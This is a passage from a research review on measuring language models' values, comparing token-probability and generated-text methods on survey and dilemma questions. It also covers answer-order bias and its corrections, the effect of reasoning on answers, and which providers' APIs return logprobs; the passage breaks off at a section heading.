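Researchers have no correct answers to check a measure against, so they need other tests. A good measure should give the same result when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. It should give a different result when the prompt adds relevant information, such as the country of the person answering. It should also predict what the model favours in concrete cases. Shen and colleagues applied all three tests to first-token probabilities, sequence scores and generated text.

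Stability alone does not show that a measure captures anything about the model. Shen and colleagues give the example of a method that always assigns equal shares to all options. Rewording the questions could not change its results, but the results would contain no information about the model. Real measurements can come close to this. Shen and colleagues' text measure spreads invalid replies equally over the options, so a model that refused every question would look perfectly stable.

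### The same question in different words

Shen and colleagues put their 206 World Values Survey questions to ten open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, and to several base models. They used three prompt styles: a plain instruction, the instruction plus the start of an answer, and the instruction plus a worked example about which animal lives in the water. They also reversed the order of the options, so that "very important" moved from A to D, or replaced the letters with labels such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. For generated text, they sampled ten replies at temperature 1.

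They then counted how often the top option changed (the mismatch rate) and used the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, to measure how far the whole distribution moved.

Sequence scores changed least on average. Their Jensen-Shannon distances were the lowest in every model, and their top option changed less often in Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. Neither first-token probabilities nor generated text was consistently steadier than the other. All three measures had high mismatch rates in mid-sized models and were steadier in larger ones.

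The lower distances are weaker evidence than the lower mismatch rates because sequence scores can flatten the distribution. In the earlier four-token example, the split went from 90–10 to 63–37. If a rewording reversed the model's preference in that example, the Jensen-Shannon distance would be 0.73 for the first-token probabilities but only 0.23 for the sequence scores.

Generated text, by contrast, is at a disadvantage because using ten samples adds noise. If a model chooses one option 60% of the time and another 40%, two sets of ten replies to the same prompt will have different majorities about 39% of the time (with ties broken at random). The other two measures don't have this noise, so text might have done better with more samples.

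The worked example may also have added some instability. Its answer was "D. Fish", and experiments in *My Answer is C* suggest that a dummy answer can make a model more likely to choose the same letter.

Most base models changed their top option more often than their instruction-tuned versions, but their probability distributions shifted less. Shen and colleagues infer that the base models gave the options similar probabilities, so a small shift was enough to change which option ranked first.

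Averaging over the three prompt styles didn't remove the effect of reordering or relabelling the options. Sequence scores were again the steadiest, and text was steadier than first-token probabilities in the Llama and Qwen families. Models that often changed their top option between prompt styles also tended to change it when the options were reordered or relabelled. The two mismatch rates had a correlation of 0.90 for first-token probabilities, 0.93 for text and 0.65 for sequence scores.

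### Why text did better on exam questions

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, favoured text answers more firmly. They gave four chat models MMLU questions, told them to reply with a single letter, and generated the replies by greedy decoding. They used a trained classifier to extract the answers. They then introduced typos, swapped words, shuffled the options or added new ones.

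The table gives the entropy of each model's answers when they shuffled the options (lower means steadier).

| Model | Mismatch between first token and text | Entropy, first token | Entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The text answer was much steadier than the first-token answer in the three models with high mismatch rates, but not in Mistral. Adding the options "Refuse", "I do not know" and "No correct answer" changed the first-token answer on up to nearly 70% of questions in the Llama 2 and Gemma models, and changed the text answer far less. In Mistral, both changed on about a quarter of the questions.

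Part of the gap came from reading the wrong token. The Llama 2 models began their replies with a space token, and Gemma usually began with "Answer:". Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the probabilities slightly steadier, but they were still less steady than the generated answers.

Several differences could explain why Shen and colleagues found no such general advantage for text:

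- A model that knows the answer to an exam question can find it wherever it appears in the list. On a value question, two options may be nearly tied, and then a small change can reverse the result under any measure.
- Greedy decoding has no sampling noise, while Shen and colleagues drew only ten replies.
- *Look at the Text* counts a refusal as an answer of its own, so a model that keeps refusing looks consistent.
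- The advantage of text grew with the mismatch rate. The newer models in Shen and colleagues' study may open with a letter more often, and one of the three prompts almost forces them to.

If the two measures rarely disagree, choosing between them will make little difference to stability. When a researcher doesn't know how often they disagree, *Look at the Text* recommends reading the generated answers.

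### Selection bias

Shuffling the options has a large effect partly because models favour certain labels or positions regardless of content. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured this selection bias in 20 models. On 1,000 exam questions with the correct answers spread equally over four letters, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. On the full exam, its accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when the researchers moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D.

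A model may favour an option because of its letter (token bias) or its place in the list (position bias). In GPT-3.5, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four letters was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters while leaving the options in place lowered it only to 5.1, but removing the letters and having the model write out its choice lowered it to 1.0. Zheng and colleagues concluded that token bias was a main cause. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) finds the shuffling evidence inconclusive because the results varied widely between models. It also reports that bias persisted when rare symbols replaced the letters.

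For value surveys, the size of the effect of answer order matters more than its cause. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, apparently because the model favoured options later in the list.

The simplest remedy is to ask the question with the options in several orders and average each option's probability:

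P(o) = (1/n) · Σ P(letter beside o in order s), over n orders s

Four options have 24 possible orders. Zheng and colleagues used four of them, moving every option along by one place each time, so that each option appeared beside each letter once.

Averaging over both orders of the options stops the letters from favouring one option, but it can also hide a strong preference. Suppose a model prefers allowing something to banning it by 90 to 10, favours the letter A over B by 95 to 5, and these odds multiply. The model then gives "allow" 99.4% when it is option A and 32.1% when it is option B. The average is 65.8%, well below the model's 90% preference for allowing.

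Zheng and colleagues' own correction, PriDe, divides out the bias instead. It assumes that

P(letter) ∝ bias towards the letter × preference for the option beside it

Over a full cycle, each letter appears beside every option once. The options' content therefore contributes equally to each letter's average log-probability, and any difference between the averages comes from the bias. PriDe estimates this bias from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and applies the correction to the rest. In the example, it would recover the 90 to 10 preference. PriDe doesn't require correct answers, so researchers can use it on value questions if they can see the letters' probabilities. But it assumes that the preference doesn't depend on the options' order, which may not hold when a model is undecided.

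*RBCorr* proposes a correction that needs less computation. It averages each answer token's log-probability over about 100 calibration questions and subtracts that average from later readings. On one set of yes-no questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. However, the calibration set needs equal numbers of questions for each correct answer, and value questions have no correct answers. If a survey always lists "very important" as A, a model that rates most things as very important will have a high average for A. RBCorr would subtract that average as bias, removing part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

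Borrowing the correction from exam questions is unlikely to help. Corrections kept at least 80% of their benefit in only 21.9% of cases when they came from another dataset, and in 10.4% when they came from another model or prompt. Rotating the value options through the letters would make the calibration fair, but it would require the extra model runs that RBCorr avoids.

Rating scales are harder to rotate, because a list such as "rather important", "not very important", "not at all important", "very important" looks odd. Shen and colleagues only reversed the order, which keeps the two extreme answers at A and D and the two middle ones at B and C. If a model has no preference but gives A 40% and the other letters 20% each, averaging over the two orders gives each extreme answer 30% and each middle answer 20%, so the model would look polarised only because it favours the letter A.

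Didenko and colleagues point out that when an API returns only text, the only workable remedy left for position bias is changing the order of the options. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose one position up to 91.67% of the time, and the researchers removed the bias only by combining all 32 versions of the prompt. *CCD-Bench* (2025) rotates ten answers, each reflecting a different group of cultures, through ten positions across 2,182 dilemmas. It describes the remaining position effects across 17 models as negligible, but 15.5% of the Eastern European answer's selections came when it was listed first, compared with the 10% expected from an even spread.

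Balancing the order of the options makes totals fairer, but individual answers can still change with the order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows that pooling all the answers reveals whether a model favours a letter, while only a comparison within each question reveals whether the order changes its answer. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), using one order instead of three changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, yet the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions depending on the order. Such switching could leave a survey average almost unchanged but might make a claim about one dilemma unreliable.

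Steadier answers aren't always better. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), averaging results over each order of the answer options and its reverse mainly reduces how often answers change, and it can do this partly by repeatedly selecting the same wrong option. Nobody would notice this on a value question, because there is no answer key to check against.

Some biases also come from an option's content. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found nearly the same bias towards popular options on knowledge questions whether it scored single tokens or full answers. Reordering the options can't remove this bias, which would be hard to tell apart from a preference on a value question.

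### Adding a country to the prompt

To test whether the measures respond to relevant context, Shen and colleagues added a persona from the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic, China, Mexico or Egypt to each prompt. They then checked whether the model's answers moved closer to real survey answers from that country. Their alignment score is

alignment = 1 − EMD / (number of options − 1)

The Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each share of probability is multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. Suppose a model always answers that family is "very important". In the Canadian sample, 16.7% of people chose the next option, 3.1% the one after that and 0.6% the last. The distance is 0.167 + 2 × 0.031 + 3 × 0.006 ≈ 0.25, which gives an alignment of 0.92.

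Adding the country improved the match for all three measures in every model, except for generated text in Llama 3.2 3B. In most models, the match improved more for first-token probabilities than for the other two measures. Generated text changed less in Falcon, Mistral and some larger models, such as Llama 3.1 70B. According to the paper's abstract, demographic context has "little effect" on free text, but the results support only the weaker claim that text usually changes less than the probabilities do.

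Shen and colleagues conclude that the text fails to capture a change in the model's underlying behaviour. But users see the text, so the probabilities could equally overstate the change. At temperature 1, a consistent gap between the two measures suggests that many replies don't open with a letter or contain no valid choice. The rule for invalid replies would also shrink any change in the text results, because these replies add the same equal share to every option whether or not the prompt names a country.

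A persona that changes a model's questionnaire answers may not have the same effect on other tasks. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that demographic personas shifted models' questionnaire answers in ways that matched human patterns, but produced no such shifts in the probabilities of replies to everyday queries.

### Predicting real people's answers

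Ahnert and colleagues gave their models much more context than just a country. In each of their 32 million simulated responses, a model had to predict a real survey respondent's answer from a description of that person. The data covered votes in the 2016 American election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, and seven questions on social and cultural change.

They compared eight methods. Two let the model answer freely and then had the same model classify its text, either as a single option or as percentages. The table shows some of the results, with ordinary first-token probabilities as the baseline. A dagger (†) marks differences from the baseline that were not statistically significant.

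| Method | Individual score, US 2016 | Individual score, Germany 2025 | Group error, Germany 2025 | Agreement, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | baseline | baseline | baseline | 0.27 |
| Restricted first token | +0.082 | +0.066† | −0.069† | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | +0.013† | +0.059† | −0.202 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | +0.148 | +0.218 | −0.287 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, then choice | +0.138 | +0.196 | −0.312 | 0.69 |
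| Verbalized distribution | +0.118 | +0.216 | −0.296 | 0.60 |
| Free text, one option | +0.127 | +0.184 | −0.306 | 0.76 |
| Free text, percentages | +0.114 | +0.177 | −0.319 | 0.69 |

The individual score is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method finds more of the people who chose each option and wrongly adds fewer others. Group error is the total variation distance between predicted and real answers within groups such as women or residents of one state, and a negative number is an improvement. Agreement is Fleiss's kappa, which measures how consistently a method gave the same answer when the options appeared as full text or with labels, in the original or reversed order. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The figures are for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters.

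Restricted choice, where the model fills in a form with one of the listed options, predicted individual votes better than first-token probabilities in all three elections. On the social questions, its advantage was only 0.015 and not significant. Verbalized distributions significantly improved group-level predictions everywhere except in the American election.

These results don't show that text is generally better than probabilities. Restricted choice and the answer prefix both use a fixed opening and allow only valid options after it, yet their agreement scores are 0.74 and 0.32. The wording of the opening, the formatting instructions and the list of tokens that count as each option could all contribute to this gap.

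The results also show that a stable method can predict badly. Among models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, first-token probabilities had the highest agreement of all eight methods, at 0.34, although methods based on token probabilities predicted individual answers poorly in small models. (The agreement figures leave out results with more than 10% invalid answers, which may flatter some methods.)

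Ahnert and colleagues advise against using methods based on token probabilities to predict human answers. Their system prompt described each model as a political scientist predicting responses. A model could correctly predict the votes of both a Trump supporter and a Clinton supporter, and its predictions would not show which candidate it would favour itself. They explicitly leave open whether their findings apply to studies of a model's own alignment.

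### From survey answers to concrete cases

Shen and colleagues tested prediction with everyday scenarios. For each survey question, GPT-4 Turbo wrote ten scenarios, each with two actions that reflected opposite answers, and GPT-4 removed examples that seemed unrealistic or irrelevant. In one scenario for the family question, someone's spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the couple's home. The person either agrees and prepares a room or suggests a nearby assisted living facility.

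The models rated each action separately. Shen and colleagues then correlated these ratings with the probability that each model gave to the matching end of the survey scale. Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3, so the probabilities accounted for about 1% to 9% of the variation in the ratings. For smaller models and those that followed instructions poorly, the correlation was negative or not significant. Generated text correlated more strongly with the ratings in some models, reaching about 0.4 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, but it had no consistent advantage.

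The scenarios may explain some of the weak correlation. A person who cares deeply about family could still choose assisted living for parents who need professional care. Shen and colleagues didn't check every example by hand. Rating an action is still answering a question, so even a higher correlation wouldn't have proved that the model would act the same way.

Song and colleagues came closer to ordinary use. They took 104 real queries, from conversations with chatbots and from requests for advice, each with five possible replies. Earlier research with 681 people had linked many of these replies to values, by checking whether people who held a value more strongly also found the reply closer to their own thinking. For each value v, Song and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities that a model gave to the linked replies:

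score(v) = average over queries of [average log P(reply | query), over replies linked to v]

They used these scores to rank ten values in eight open-weight models, and compared the rankings with the models' answers to two versions of a standard values questionnaire. The rankings from the two versions had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other, but only 0.31 and 0.28 with the rankings from the replies. The correlation between the longer version's rankings and those from the replies ranged from −0.08 in Qwen 3 30B to 0.72 in Qwen 2.5 72B.

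In this study, log-probabilities represent behaviour, while Shen and colleagues use them to measure values. The two uses differ in the text the model has to continue. The probability of "A" after a survey question indicates how the model would fill in a survey, while the probability of a paragraph of advice measures how likely the model is to give that advice. Neither result shows that log-probabilities in general are closer to behaviour than generated text is.

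The replies in Song and colleagues' test were also somewhat untypical of the models. The researchers ranked each set of five by probability alongside ten replies that the model had generated. The most probable of the five came 5.7th on average, whereas it would have come about 2.7th if the five had been ordinary samples from the model. The scores therefore show which of the supplied replies a model is more likely to give, but the model might usually give a different reply altogether. Adding up log-probabilities also gives long replies lower scores, although the gap between questionnaires and replies remained significant when Song and colleagues corrected for length.

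The set of permitted answers can matter as much as the scoring method. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both tasks, the value rankings from the two tasks had a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let the model answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract comparisons and dropped those answers from the ranking.

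This change makes sense if forced comparisons turn weak preferences into definite ones. But when the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because few definite choices remained. Mahajan and colleagues used only generated answers. In principle, token probabilities could also identify weak preferences, even in a forced choice.

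Stricter tests look at what models do after they choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. They found stable preferences for certain kinds of work, and these were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. But a stable preference may affect only some behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models' measured preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

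## Reasoning models and hidden reasoning

The probability a reasoning model assigns to an answer token depends on the reasoning it has already written. If that reasoning ends with "confidentiality matters more here, so I should choose B", the model will almost certainly answer B, but its reasoning may end differently the next time it is asked the same question.

### One chain and the average over chains

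Let c stand for a chain of reasoning. A researcher who lets the model reason once and then reads the probability of option o gets P(o | x, c). As with the openings of a reply, the model's answer distribution is the average over all the chains it might write:

P(o | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(o | x, c), over all chains c

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a doctor should warn a patient's sister about a hereditary disease when the patient has forbidden it. Option A is to warn her, and option B is to stay silent. The figures in this example are invented.

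| Chain of reasoning | Share of chains | Probability of A afterwards | Probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 70% | 99% | 1% |
| Favours B | 30% | 1% | 99% |
| Average over chains | | 69.6% | 30.4% |

Each reading gives one option a probability of 99%. If ten researchers each ran the model once, about seven would report 99% for the answer that the doctor should warn the sister, and about three would report 99% for the answer that the doctor should not. None of them would see that the answers split about 70 to 30 across runs.

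Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* that probabilities read before the model reasons, based on the prompt alone, may not reflect the answers it gives after generating a chain of reasoning.

### What open weights allow

With an open-weight model, a researcher can estimate the answer distribution by sampling many chains, reading the options' probabilities at the end of each, and averaging them. This is hardly more efficient than counting the final answers. In the doctor example, about 95% of the variance in the answers comes from which chain the model writes. Averaging removes only the other 5%, which comes from the choice of letter afterwards, so the researcher needs nearly as many chains either way. Ahnert and colleagues found that reasoning models took orders of magnitude more computing time per answer than methods that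 read token probabilities without reasoning.

Temperature also affects the reasoning chains. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) sampled DeepSeek-R1 models at a temperature of 0.6, as the developer recommends. This is a sensible way to reproduce normal use, but the resulting answer shares may differ from those at temperature 1.

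Open weights also let a researcher rerun the model from a fixed chain or an edited one. Sampling the final answer many times after the same chain shows how much uncertainty remains. Editing the chain can show which parts of it mattered. If deleting a sentence about the patient's confidentiality lowers the probability of B from 99% to 60%, that sentence had a large effect on the answer.

Ni and colleagues lengthened models' reasoning by replacing the end marker with the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop reasoning. They did this with models of up to 70 billion parameters, but not with the full DeepSeek-R1, because they used it through an API that didn't allow the replacement. DeepSeek-R1's weights are available to download, so researchers who run the model themselves could use this method.

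### An empty reasoning block

Skipping the reasoning takes much less compute. Many reasoning models mark the start and end of their reasoning with special tokens, and a researcher can insert both markers with nothing between them. The next token should then belong to the answer. Laubrock did this for reasoning models whose prompt format opens a reasoning block, to compare the probabilities of two answer words directly.

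Like the answer-prefix method, inserting an empty reasoning block keeps only one term of the average, the one for an empty chain, which the model may almost never produce. It also skips the reasoning that the developer trained the model to do before answering. In the doctor example, the model might give A a probability of 55% or 90% after an empty block, and we could not infer from either figure that 70% of the chains end in A.

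Coverage only partly guards against this. Laubrock excluded a condition from his statistical comparisons if the two answers together held less than 30% of the probability. That check can detect when a model isn't answering the question at all, but a model with 99% coverage after an empty reasoning block could still answer differently after reasoning.

Some models have an official setting that turns reasoning off. Answers in that mode are worth measuring in their own right because users can get them. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested how much the setting affects moral verdicts, using 100 scenarios and three replies per scenario in each mode. The table shows how often turning reasoning on changed each model's majority verdict, and how much each model reasoned.

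| Model | Verdicts that changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 2,639 |

These changes are small, and some may be due to chance, since the three replies within a mode also gave differing verdicts on up to seven scenarios. Turning reasoning off may do little harm in a study that needs only the leading answer. But three replies are too few to show whether a 90–10 split became 60–40, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen ran at temperature 0, which hides most of the spread.

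The reasoning settings aren't equivalent across models. Gemini's "off" condition was its lowest reasoning level, which still allows a little reasoning, and Claude's "on" condition produced so few tokens that it may have been nearly the same as its "off" condition.

### When the chain is hidden

Some providers hide the chain or return only a summary of it. If the service still returns logprobs for the visible answer, a researcher might get 99% for A in one call and 99% for B in the next. The researcher can tell from these numbers that the chains lead to different answers, but not which consideration made the difference. A summary may help explain it, but can't replace the chain, because the model computed the probability from the original tokens. Feeding the summary back to the model would measure its answer to a new prompt.

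The missing text could matter a good deal on contested questions. Kamath and colleagues read 100 chains in which models judged how likely one event was to follow from another, and in 90 of them the model explicitly considered alternative outcomes. On a value question, a model might likewise weigh the opposing side seriously before giving its answer token a probability of 99%. A researcher who sees only that probability can't tell whether the model considered the other side.

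Researchers lose more information when the service returns only text, without logprobs, which Kamath and colleagues say is the case for most leading reasoning models. The model in the doctor example reaches a firm conclusion in each chain, but those conclusions conflict. A second, hypothetical model might end every chain undecided, with 70% on A and 30% on B. Both would choose A in about 70% of their replies, so a researcher who sees only final answers can't distinguish them. With open weights, the researcher could do so by holding one chain fixed and sampling several answers.

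The length of a hidden reasoning chain is a poor substitute for its content. In Kamath and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 wrote longer chains about items on which people disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.50. This correlation is with disagreement among people, so a long chain doesn't show that the model's own answers would vary.

Repeated sampling still works for estimating the overall distribution. Each call samples a new chain of reasoning and then an answer, so the share of answers choosing A approaches P(A | x) over many calls, even if the researcher never sees the reasoning. The calls must be independent. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, kept the conversation history within each simulated interview but cleared it before the next one, so earlier interviews couldn't influence later answers. Researchers can also estimate the distribution only at settings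 the provider permits. Madur, for example, could not run Claude's extended thinking at temperature 0.

### Reasoning and simulated survey answers

Ahnert and colleagues ran two of the open-weight models they tested, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, they measured first-token probabilities at the token immediately after the reasoning. Token-probability methods tended to produce invalid responses, especially with reasoning models, so these models evidently don't always give an answer option right after their reasoning.

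Reasoning also didn't consistently improve the predictions. The table shows how the estimated scores changed when reasoning was on, averaged over all eight methods. The differences are calculated from the paper's regression results, which don't include a test of their statistical significance.

| Change with reasoning on | US 2016 | Germany 2017 | Germany 2025 | Social questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
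| Individual score, Qwen3 8B | 0.000 | −0.030 | −0.021 | +0.028 |
| Individual score, Qwen3 32B | −0.045 | −0.058 | −0.031 | +0.036 |
| Group error, Qwen3 8B | −0.042 | −0.033 | +0.032 | −0.009 |
| Group error, Qwen3 32B | +0.021 | +0.043 | +0.080 | −0.011 |

With reasoning, the larger model predicted votes less accurately in all three elections, for both individuals and groups, but did better on the questions about social and cultural change. Part of the drop in individual scores may come from formatting, because Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid responses as wrong. Formatting is a less likely explanation for the drop in group scores, which leave out runs with more than 10% invalid responses.

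Group predictions are also less affected by any single reasoning chain than most studies of a model's own values are. Each simulated person gets a separate prompt and chain, so an average over thousands of people is also an average over thousands of chains. A study that asks a model one value question and reads the probabilities after one chain does no such averaging.

### Whether reasoning narrows the distribution

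There is good evidence that a model's probabilities are less spread out after a single chain of reasoning than when it answers immediately. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score chatbot replies from 1 to 9, either immediately or after a brief explanation. The scores were then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On one set of replies, explaining first reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.101 to 0.060. The paper attributes this to the model committing to one line of reasoning.

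The lost spread contained useful information. With the mean of the distribution as the score, Llama picked the better of two replies 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% of the time with one.

But the study used one greedy chain per judgement instead of averaging over several. In the doctor example, if A counts as 1 and B as 0, the standard deviation is 0.46 for the whole answer distribution and 0.10 after any single chain. If the model would also split 70–30 without reasoning, a study with one chain per question would report a drop from 0.46 to 0.10, even though the model's answers were as divided with reasoning as without it.

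Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling 30 complete answers per item from each of eight reasoning models. The answers almost never varied as much as those of the 25 to 30 people who rated the same item. However, the main comparison included no models that answered without reasoning, so it can't show that reasoning caused the low variation. In a follow-up, Claude Opus 4.6 gave nearly identical answers each time without returning any reasoning. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high did not significantly change the median rating on any of 30 items, but the spread of answers can change even when the median doesn't.

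How a model was trained may matter more than whether it reasons. Ni and colleagues asked models to predict what share of people would apply a label, such as hate speech, to a text. They compared ordinary chat models, the same models told to reason step by step, and DeepSeek-R1 models, whose reasoning was trained on problems with checkable answers. On the most contested examples, the R1 models generally did worse than their chat counterparts, while step-by-step reasoning generally helped the chat models. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would find more helpful, and the prompt had no worked examples, the average error was 27 percentage points for chat models that answered immediately, 20 for those that reasoned step by step, and 24 for the R1 models. With such prompts, the R1 models beat the immediate answers on four of the five datasets. The test measured how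 well models predict other people's disagreement, so it is weak evidence about the spread of a model's own judgements.

Reasoning can also shift a value judgement without narrowing or widening it. Hosseini and colleagues gave models cases in which two patients needed the same kidney and one had a history of behaviour such as heavy drinking. Turning on reasoning made most model families hold that patient more responsible. If it changed the allocation at all, it made the models more likely to choose at random between the patients, which was already their usual answer.

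Madur tested whether reasoning brings different models closer together. On the 21 scenarios where the five models disagreed without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 when they reasoned. The increase is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Scenarios chosen for their disagreement also tend to show less of it when measured again, even if reasoning has no effect. On the other 79 scenarios, the models agreed perfectly without reasoning, so agreement could only fall. Over all 100, agreement was almost the same in both modes, at 0.78 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so new disagreements must have offset most of the gain.

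## What closed APIs return and what they withhold

Several of the newest closed models don't return token probabilities at any setting. Access rules differ between providers and sometimes between versions of the same model. They also change quickly, so any list of them should be dated.

### The providers in late 2026

According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests must leave out logprobs, temperature and top-p unless the reasoning effort setting is "none", which turns reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have a "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives "low" as that model's lowest level. Under these rules, no request to OpenAI's most capable model can return logprobs. Upgrading from GPT-6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, also removes access to them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists "none" for the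 previous generation without excluding any models.

User reports suggest that the rule has not been applied consistently. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user lost logprobs after moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got logprobs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but one found that asking for two or more alternatives per position caused a server error in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A later post reports that a request for 20 alternatives worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini. Researchers who plan to use logprobs from an OpenAI model should therefore test the exact request first.

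xAI's rule depends on the model's version. Older Grok models can return up to eight alternatives per position, according to xAI's *Chat Completions*, but logprobs aren't available for grok-4.20 and newer models. The API ignores a request for them without giving an error. xAI let users turn reasoning off in grok-4.3, but grok-4.5, grok-4.6 and grok-4.7 always reason, as SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* explains. (SpaceXSI is the company name in some of xAI's newer documentation.)

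Google officially introduced log-probabilities (logprobs) on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see why Gemini chose one word over another, with up to 20 alternatives per position. In 2026, a user asked on Google's developer forum why two newer models no longer returned logprobs, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did (J_Kvt, 2026, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). A reply said that this was intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

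It's unclear whether the reply came from a Google employee, so it is weaker evidence than a statement in the documentation would be. An error message from Google's API is better evidence. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user quotes the message for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, "Logprobs is not supported for this model."

Neither thread covers Gemini 4. Google lists "low" as the lowest reasoning level for Gemini 4 Argon and the newer Hydrogen and Carbon models, so users can't turn reasoning off in any of the three. Whether these models return logprobs is unconfirmed.

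For Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, the evidence is older and comes from researchers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* records which models returned logprobs between June and October 2025. The researchers used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies running the models. They got no logprobs for Claude Sonnet 4 on Google's cloud or for four models that Mistral ran itself. They got logprobs for DeepSeek V3, but from the hosting company Nebius. A developer's own API could return more or less than OpenRouter does, so these results don't show what the three companies offer directly. *Beyond Sycophancy*, from 2026, reports that logprobs were available for DeepSeek-V3.2 but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

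In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed entry.

| Models | Logprobs | Can users turn reasoning off? | Reasoning text | Date and type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | Hidden in earlier models, summary optional | Provider's documentation, late 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off; number of alternatives unconfirmed | Yes | Hidden in earlier models, summary optional | Provider's documentation, late 2026 |
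| Google: Gemini 4 Argon, Hydrogen, Carbon | – | No | – | Provider's documentation, late 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash | No | Not in 3 Pro | Hidden by default, summary optional | Error message and forum posts, 2026; documentation for reasoning |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, up to 20 alternatives | Yes | – | Documentation, 2025; forum post, 2026 |
| xAI: grok-4.7 | No | No | Summary; full text only in encrypted form | Provider's documentation, November 2026 |
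| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | No | Yes in 4.5 | – | Research papers, 2025–2026 |
| Mistral: Medium 3, Large 2, Small, NeMo | No | – | – | Research paper, 2025 |
| DeepSeek: V3 hosted by Nebius | Yes | – | – | Research paper, 2025 |

Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, says users can request a summary of a model's hidden reasoning but may not get one every time. It warns that trying to extract the raw reasoning by other means may violate its use policy and lead to a suspension. Google returns only the final output by default and offers reasoning summaries as an option, according to *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese version of its guide to reasoning.

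Some services also return an encrypted version of the reasoning. A developer can send it back with the next message so that the model keeps its earlier reasoning. But a researcher can't read or edit this text, as they could with an open-weight model.

The documentation from OpenAI and xAI states these rules without giving reasons. On Google's forum, LossFunctionary asked in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* why a newer Google interface had no logprobs option. Someone whose role is also unconfirmed answered that "we" had simplified the interface by removing alternative replies, so that developers get a single best answer. This explains why the interface returns one reply, but not why it leaves out the probabilities of that reply's tokens. Providers may also want to protect their models from copying, since token probabilities give a competitor more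 to train an imitation on than text alone.

### How much a missing option could have

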